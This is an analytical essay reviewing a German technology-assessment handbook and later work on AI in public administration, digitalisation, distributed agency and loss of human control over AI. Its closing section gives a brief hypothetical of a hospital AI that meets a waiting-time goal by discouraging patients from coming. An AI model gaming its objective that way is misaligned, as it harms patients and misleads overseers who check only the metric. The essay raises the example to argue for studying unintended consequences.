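Use of AI has grown from a low base. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Distributed-Ledger-Technologie in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Evers-Wölk, Kluge and Steiger 2022), a TAB report to the Bundestag, drew on a survey in which 5.9% of agency heads had introduced AI or were doing so, and 27.2% were planning projects. The report also found that many projects labelled as AI were conventional software. An inquiry by the party Die Linke in January 2023 found over 100 AI applications within the federal government's remit, according to the questioners' text in a government reply (Bundesregierung 2024). A later paper by the Deutscher Bundestag gives a figure of over 200 for the following year. Given the TAB report's finding about labels, part of this increase may come from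 more software being called AI.

In most of the recent examples, a human stays in charge. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2026), the federal employment agency, listed its main AI applications in January 2026. One transfers data from job advertisements into the agency's software, and staff confirm or correct its suggestions. Others recognise training and study certificates in child-benefit cases and so partly automate approval. As described, these applications resemble both the "Saviour" and "Traces of AI" scenarios. Telling which is closer would require knowing how often staff correct a suggestion and how much time they have to check it, which the list doesn't include.

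The government and parliament are still discussing the limits of AI in federal administrative decisions, and in August 2026 the government replied to a parliamentary inquiry on the subject, *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (2026). The public seems to want help from AI more than decisions by it. The trade press article *Bitkom: 70 Prozent wollen KI-Unterstützung im Amt* (2026) reports a survey by the digital industry association Bitkom, in which 70% wanted AI support with applications to authorities but only 12% would leave the checking and the decision entirely to AI. Bitkom's members sell such systems and benefit from signs of demand, so the 12% is more convincing than the 70%. The results fit neither the euphoria of the "Fabulous world" scenario nor the backlash of "Traces of AI".

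The motive for using AI is similar to that in "Saviour", but with a staff shortage instead of an economic crisis. In *Was der EU AI Act für die Verwaltung bedeutet*, Faber (2026) describes high hopes for AI as many officials retire, but warns that the EU's AI Act could greatly slow its use in town halls. The four scenarios treat regulation mainly as a German matter, so they hardly prepare a reader for this dispute. Public administration is also lagging behind in building AI skills, according to a German Economic Institute study covered in the news report *IW-Studie* (2026).

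Some well-known suppliers are German. About 1,100 employees of the district of Bergstraße use a chatbot from a Telekom company, according to *KI im Amt* (2026), a guest article in Behörden Spiegel. In the same article, the head of the district denies that AI has anything to do with saving money. Moritz Heuberger (probably the Potsdam researcher of that name among the 17 experts of 2018) also named SAP and Telekom in a parliamentary question about the prototype of an AI-based "Deutschland-App" for citizens. Jarzombek answered for the digital ministry in *Schriftliche Frage des Abgeordneten Dr. Moritz Heuberger* (2026). But a German supplier can build on a foreign model, so these contracts don't rule out the dependence described in "Saviour".

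The federal government has also moved slightly towards "StaaKI". Its AI task force presented a first joint roadmap to 2030, which Menzel (2026), in *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*, summarises as more computing power, capable models and, above all, wide use. This is a national programme, but it falls far short of a state that pools all its data and tightly controls industry.

The scenarios' biggest omission is generative AI. Opiela and colleagues had in mind learning algorithms for clearly bounded tasks, which was reasonable in 2018. "Traces of AI" even assumed that progress would stop, but it continued. As a result, no scenario has officials drafting texts with a general-purpose chatbot. In July 2026 the Bundesregierung (2026) had to answer questions about its own use of generative AI, after *DIE ZEIT* reported that at least one speech by the digital minister was entirely AI-generated.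 According to Bitkom's *KI-Hilfe bei Amtsdeutsch und Behördenschreiben* (2026), one person in nine has already used AI in dealing with authorities, and another 27% can imagine doing so. The scenario of a freelancer without an assistant was a good guess, but chatbots have since made such help much easier to get.

Wikimedia Deutschland's *Generative KI für die Verwaltung?* proposes a test for generative AI tools, modelled on the legal principle of proportionality. An authority would ask whether its purpose is legitimate, whether the tool can serve it, whether a less harmful tool would do as well, and whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The association doubts that chatbots can provide reliable information and suspects that larger models are reaching their limits. That suspicion now looks wrong, but the test doesn't depend on it. If a simple database query answers a question correctly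 every time, an authority doesn't need a language model for it, however good the model is.

### Vision assessment

Researchers in vision assessment study how pictures of the future affect the present, whereas foresight researchers produce such pictures. Andreas Lösch, Maximilian Roßmann and Christoph Schneider wrote the handbook's chapter on vision assessment, which includes an extract from a "discourse tableau", presumably a table for sorting what people say about a vision. If the goal were to turn Germany into an "AI nation" by 2030, a foresight researcher would ask what could happen by then, while a researcher assessing the vision would ask who uses the phrase, what money and rules it helps them obtain, and which alternatives it pushes aside. The phrase has these effects even if Germany misses the goal.

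Even carefully neutral scenarios can have such effects. Cuhls recalls three stories that a foresight team wrote for the federal research ministry between 2007 and 2009. One was a fictional newspaper report about an accident with a self-driving car. The ministry feared that readers would think the stories described the present, and they were never published. In a later project on food systems, one participant said a bleak scenario had finally shown her group what it was fighting against.

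*Exekutive KI 2030* would itself be a good subject for vision assessment. The experts had discussed a counter-scenario with almost no AI, and Opiela and colleagues stress that using AI in administration is not inevitable. Yet all four published scenarios include AI, and the counter-scenario appears only as a list of obstacles to its use, such as poor data, unclear liability and a lack of trust. Readers of that list will naturally see an office without AI as a problem to solve rather than a possible choice.

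## What the handbook says about digitalisation and AI

One of the handbook's 29 chapters, by the sociologist Jan-Felix Schrape, deals with digitalisation as a field, and none deals with AI alone. The 14-page chapter covers four phases of the digital transformation, then TA in a digitalised society, and ends with an outlook on AI and society. The publisher's contents list only names the phases, but Schrape had dated and described nearly the same four in an article for Ritschel and Müller's *Big Data als Theorieersatz* (2016), an issue of a social science journal.

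### Four phases of digitalisation

The idea of an information society emerged in the 1960s and 1970s. Early computers were so expensive that few people saw one. The UNIVAC I of 1951 took up 35 square metres and cost up to 1.5 million dollars, and about fifty were sold, according to Schrape's textbook *Digitale Transformation*. Cheaper, wardrobe-sized machines spread from about 1960 and set off the first academic debate, at North American universities, about what computers would do to society. In 1967 the lawyer Arthur Miller warned that everyone's personal file would keep growing and that success in life would increasingly depend on what was in it. Karl Steinbuch, a German computing pioneer, feared in 1971 that a few providers would control increasingly centralised information systems.

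In the 1980s and 1990s computers entered everyday life. Some Germans expected *Bildschirmtext*, an early online service, to let citizens take part directly in major decisions. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 for a more ordinary reason, because large organisations could no longer find their own documents. The amount of data was already overwhelming people. To cope with this, the computer scientist Peter Denning suggested in 1990 using machines that recognise and predict patterns in data without having to understand what they mean.

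The data corporations rose in the 2000s. Apple's annual revenue grew from 6.2 billion dollars in 2003 to 233.7 billion in 2015, and Google's from 1.5 billion to 74.9 billion. The entrepreneur Tim O'Reilly asked in 2005 who owned the data, but most of the debate about "Web 2.0" concerned the hope that users would displace the mass media and make politics more democratic.

Since about 2010, society has become aware of how far digitalisation reaches. Insurers try out prices based on customers' self-tracking data, and police forces try to predict crimes from data on people's movements. Schrape warns against trusting such data too much. Algorithms find correlations, not causes, and they find more accidental correlations as the amount of data grows. One of his examples is the close match between the number of non-commercial rocket launches worldwide and the number of sociology doctorates in the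 United States.

The handbook covers TA in a separate section after the phases, but TA's history runs alongside them. The US Congress founded its Office of Technology Assessment in the first phase, and TA practitioners began to involve citizens in the second. Around the end of the third, Orwat and two colleagues drew attention to "software as institution", the idea that software can work like a rule, for instance by determining who may use a file or complete a purchase. Grunwald (2024) takes up this debate again in *Understanding the Digital Transformation*. In the fourth phase, Schrape himself and Ulrich Dolata asked in *TATuP* whether apps were democratising the software market.

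Schrape concludes that people have attached much the same hopes and fears to digital data since the 1960s, and that the radical versions have hardly ever come true. Even so, the predictions attract attention, create business opportunities and help people justify decisions. He also points out in *Digitale Transformation* that modern societies have long been used to relying on devices whose workings most people can't follow, which suggests that the opacity of AI is less new than it looks.

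This helps temper excitement, but it is weak evidence about what AI will do. Some of the old fears came true later than expected. Steinbuch's warning was fairly accurate, as Schrape's own revenue figures suggest, and Denning's description of pattern-finding machines fits machine learning fairly well.

### Who decides what autonomy means

The handbook's editors, Böschen and colleagues, go further than Schrape in thinking that the ever closer connection between digital technology and society creates entirely new kinds of problems and makes new demands on the quality of TA. Their examples are new channels of communication and the speed at which messages now take effect.

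The editors write about AI mainly under cultural position work. They argue that influential developers and producers of technology now reshape and dominate old ideas such as progress, autonomy and freedom, often with economic interests involved. They want technology assessment researchers to question these ideas and so defend a public culture in which people can weigh social rights, individual claims and collective influence over technology against each other. They also mention that the dispute over transhumanism, the project of improving human bodies and minds by technical means, revived the question of whether humans should accept any limits.

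The editors don't apply this to a particular product, but the word "autonomous" is an easy case. In April 2026 acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, published *Mensch und Gesellschaft in der digitalen Transformation* by Neuberger, Bimmer and seven colleagues, including Grunwald. The paper distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. For people it means making one's own laws, which is part of human dignity. For machines it usually just means that nobody intervenes while the machine pursues a goal that people have set. A company that sells an "autonomous" assistant benefits from the first meaning, even though its product is autonomous only in the second sense.

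Another case is the slogan that society must become "fit" for digitalisation. Grunwald criticised it in 2024, and Neuberger and colleagues do so again, because it treats digitalisation as something that happens by itself and leaves people only to adapt. The slogan repeats the old *Sachzwang* argument that TA arose to dispute.

### Actions shared between people and machines

The chapter by Martin Meister and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer on distributed agency may be the most useful for judging AI. Distributed agency means that people and machines can each carry out part of an action. On a holiday flight, for example, the pilot flies the plane, the autopilot also flies it for much of the way, and the airline has decided where it goes.

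The chapter begins with concepts of such shared action. Schulz-Schaeffer had developed one of them with the sociologist Werner Rammert in 2002. They treat agency as a matter of degree, with three levels:

- **Effect:** something acts if it changes the course of events, as a speed bump does when it slows a car.
- **Choice:** it could also have done something else, like a navigation system that picks one of several routes.
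- **Intention:** people explain its behaviour by what it wants, for instance when they say that a chess program is trying to protect its queen.

The same levels apply to people, who often act at the lower ones, for example when they click through a routine form. A researcher can therefore describe how people and machines share an action without first deciding whether machines have minds.

The chapter then discusses the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can easily steer a technology only while its effects are still unknown. The last section explores ways TA can use the concepts of agency.

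A plausible link between the two is that developers divide the work between people and machines early on. A prototype shows which decisions they have handed to the machine, long before anybody can measure the effects on jobs or health. Meister and Schulz-Schaeffer took a similar view in an earlier article on prototypes, from 2017, which described laboratory settings as anticipations of the future that developers have actually built. Studying prototypes eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because people may share the work quite differently in daily use. An official who carefully checks every suggestion during a trial may stop doing so when the caseload grows.

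A hypothetical example, which is not from the handbook, illustrates how the concept can be used. Suppose a health authority lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, and physician oversight decreases in stages.

| Patients | What the physician does | What the physician can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | A wrong prescription |
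| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Further use of a wrong treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Further use, if the case is in the sample |

The AI acts on the level of effect at every stage, because its choice influences which treatment a patient gets. It also acts on the level of choice, though within narrow limits. The level of intention adds little, since we can explain why the system picked a cream without attributing wishes to it. All of this can stay the same between the 100th patient and the 101st, while the physician moves from approving treatments beforehand to reviewing them afterwards. The same software then completes an action that it could previously only propose, a change that a regulator would miss by asking only how capable the AI was.

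The concept doesn't settle who should be held responsible for a mistake, and it can't show whether a physician who approves 100 prescriptions has really examined them. In the "Saviour" scenario for public administration, officials also formally made the decisions.

Such stages would be a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma, because the authority could learn from a few patients before many depended on the service. But 500 patients would mostly teach it about common mistakes. If one patient in 1,000 suffered serious harm from a wrong prescription, there would be about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that none of the first 500 would be harmed. The first such case would then probably come when the physician was checking only samples and more people relied on the service.

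### How much is missing

The handbook covers digital technology more widely than its single field chapter on the subject suggests. The mobility chapter, for example, has sections on telematics and automated driving, and the foresight chapter includes AI scenarios. Mahshid Sotoudeh's chapter on TA in companies has a section on digitalisation and another on users who help to make the products they use, especially digital ones. Grobe's chapter on participation covers digital formats.

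Schrape's chapter takes up less than 3% of the book's pages, and only its last part covers AI. The book went to press in the spring of 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the omission of chatbots is understandable. But a chapter on AI would have been possible in 2021, because AI was already a political subject. The scenarios for public administration date from 2018, and a German scientists' association had set up a study group partly about AI by then.

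The editors can reply that they meant the book as a guide to producing TA knowledge. On this view, a reader who has learned from it to draw system boundaries, build scenarios and notice hidden values can apply these skills to a technology that didn't exist in 2021. The prescription example partly supports this view, because a concept that predates chatbots still shows what changes when a physician stops approving each decision.

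The reply is only partly convincing, because the editors gave the life sciences, mobility and energy a chapter each, so they evidently thought some fields needed separate treatment. TA also needs to work especially quickly when it deals with AI. Grunwald has since pointed out that reflection takes time, both to deliberate and to get the results into decisions. If a TA project on an AI model takes two years, parliament may end up with advice on a model that hardly anybody still uses. It would be better to study the arrangements around the model, such as who checks its output, because these change more slowly.

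### What TA researchers have added since

The German-speaking TA network (NTA) took up digitalisation at two conferences soon after the handbook went to press. The first, in May 2021, was about democracy, and Bogner, Decker and colleagues (2022) published its papers in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Demokratie*. Their introduction, *Technikfolgenabschätzung und die Zukunft der Demokratie*, lists the questions that kept coming up, including whether people can still see themselves as autonomous, or at least decisive, actors in the age of big data and AI.

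The contributors disagree about digitalisation. Gerda Falkner thinks democracy is in danger if digitalisation continues on its present course. Brigitte Huber thinks people overestimate how much filter bubbles polarise politics, and finds that social media tend to make young people more political. Maria Pawelec argues that deepfakes, usually associated with election manipulation, can also be used for satire and education. Marc Mölders writes about procedures in which stakeholders help correct biased algorithms. Ulrich Smeddinck studied the search for a German nuclear waste site and found that online procedures leave little room for building trust, so he recommends meeting in person for such cases.

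About 150 people attended the next conference, on digitalisation and culture, in Bern in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out. The volume, *Gestreamt, gelikt, flüchtig* (Ehrensperger, Behringer and colleagues, 2024), includes chapters on AI art, deepfakes and the responsible use of AI-processed information by rescue services. Behringer and Ehrensperger's introduction, written after the conference, mentions generative AI and the Hollywood actors' protests against the use of AI. The heading of one part is a question about whether algorithms have decision-making power and control, but its two contributions are about online discussion and deepfakes. Control here seems to mean influence over what people see and believe.

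TAB responded to generative AI fairly quickly, publishing a background paper by Steffen Albrecht in April 2023 on how ChatGPT and other language models work and on their possible uses and likely effects. TAB staff also meet the group of members of parliament responsible for TA every month, according to the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025*, which gives them a regular way to report such findings. The TA institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) monitors new topics for the Austrian parliament. Its *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2025) gives six pages to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, alongside entries on humanoid robots and smart implants. Short entries like these can appear much faster than a handbook chapter.

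### Gradual disruption

Grunwald's idea of gradual disruption is the most ambitious of the later contributions. People usually call an event disruptive if it suddenly breaks up stable conditions, but Grunwald also applies the term to breaks that develop gradually. A drive belt in an old car wears a little every day but works reliably until it snaps. Something similar could happen to societies as they digitalise, and because each step is small, nobody sees a reason to intervene.

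Grunwald's clearest example is cash. Card payment at first gave customers more choice. As it becomes the norm, cash disappears, until people have only one way to pay, which depends on a working internet. Grunwald calls such total dependence a latent disruption. He thinks society became completely dependent on many digital infrastructures long ago.

He extends the argument to AI systems that make or prepare decisions in the police and social services. These systems are opaque, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, increases the dependence. This part is convincing, and TA researchers could test it by tracking how often staff overrule a system and whether they do so less over time.

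Another of Grunwald's four examples, the "loss of the future", is weaker. He fears that because AI learns from past data, people who rely on it will extend old patterns instead of imagining new ones. This is a real danger when a bank uses old loans to judge new customers, but the argument doesn't hold for AI in general. Chess programs that learn by playing against themselves need no human games, and they have found moves that surprised grandmasters.

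Grunwald says he is writing about what is possible, not what is probable. That is reasonable for early warning, but his account does little to help a parliament with a limited budget decide which gradual disruption to prevent first.

### Loss of human control over AI

Some German-language TA dealt with loss of human control over AI before the handbook appeared. A passage in *Digitale Medien und Unterricht* explains why the Federation of German Scientists (VDW) set up a study group on the consequences of digitalisation. The VDW saw strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities like a human's, as a probable new threat to the world, and the passage discusses it directly after climate change and nuclear weapons. In April 2018 the group published its first statement, on the Asilomar principles, a list of rules for developing AI safely. It later produced *Wie wir leben wollen*, a compendium on digitalisation,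 networking and AI edited by Schmiedchen, Kratzer and colleagues.

Grunwald worries instead that people lose control by handing over one decision after another until they can no longer manage without the system. This can happen even if the machine has no aims of its own and works exactly as its makers intended. TA is well suited to studying this kind of loss because researchers can use surveys and observation in offices and hospitals.

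Neuberger and colleagues come closer to the VDW's concern, though cautiously. They report that Germans see benefits in AI, especially for diagnosing diseases, but worry most about losing control and autonomy. They want society to keep control over how AI reaches decisions, and they think the effects of AI agents and artificial general intelligence can hardly be assessed at present. They propose that people define the goals of so-called autonomous systems and be able to check that the systems keep to them.

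The second half of this remedy is the difficult one. In their view, a machine would be truly autonomous only if it could set its own goals and regulate its own behaviour. But a system can escape control without doing either. If a hospital tells an AI to shorten waiting times, the AI may do so by discouraging patients from coming, a method nobody wanted. Checking whether the system keeps to its goal would not reveal the problem, because waiting times would be shorter. Somebody would have to look at the patients who stayed away, and TA researchers are trained to study unintended consequences of this sort.
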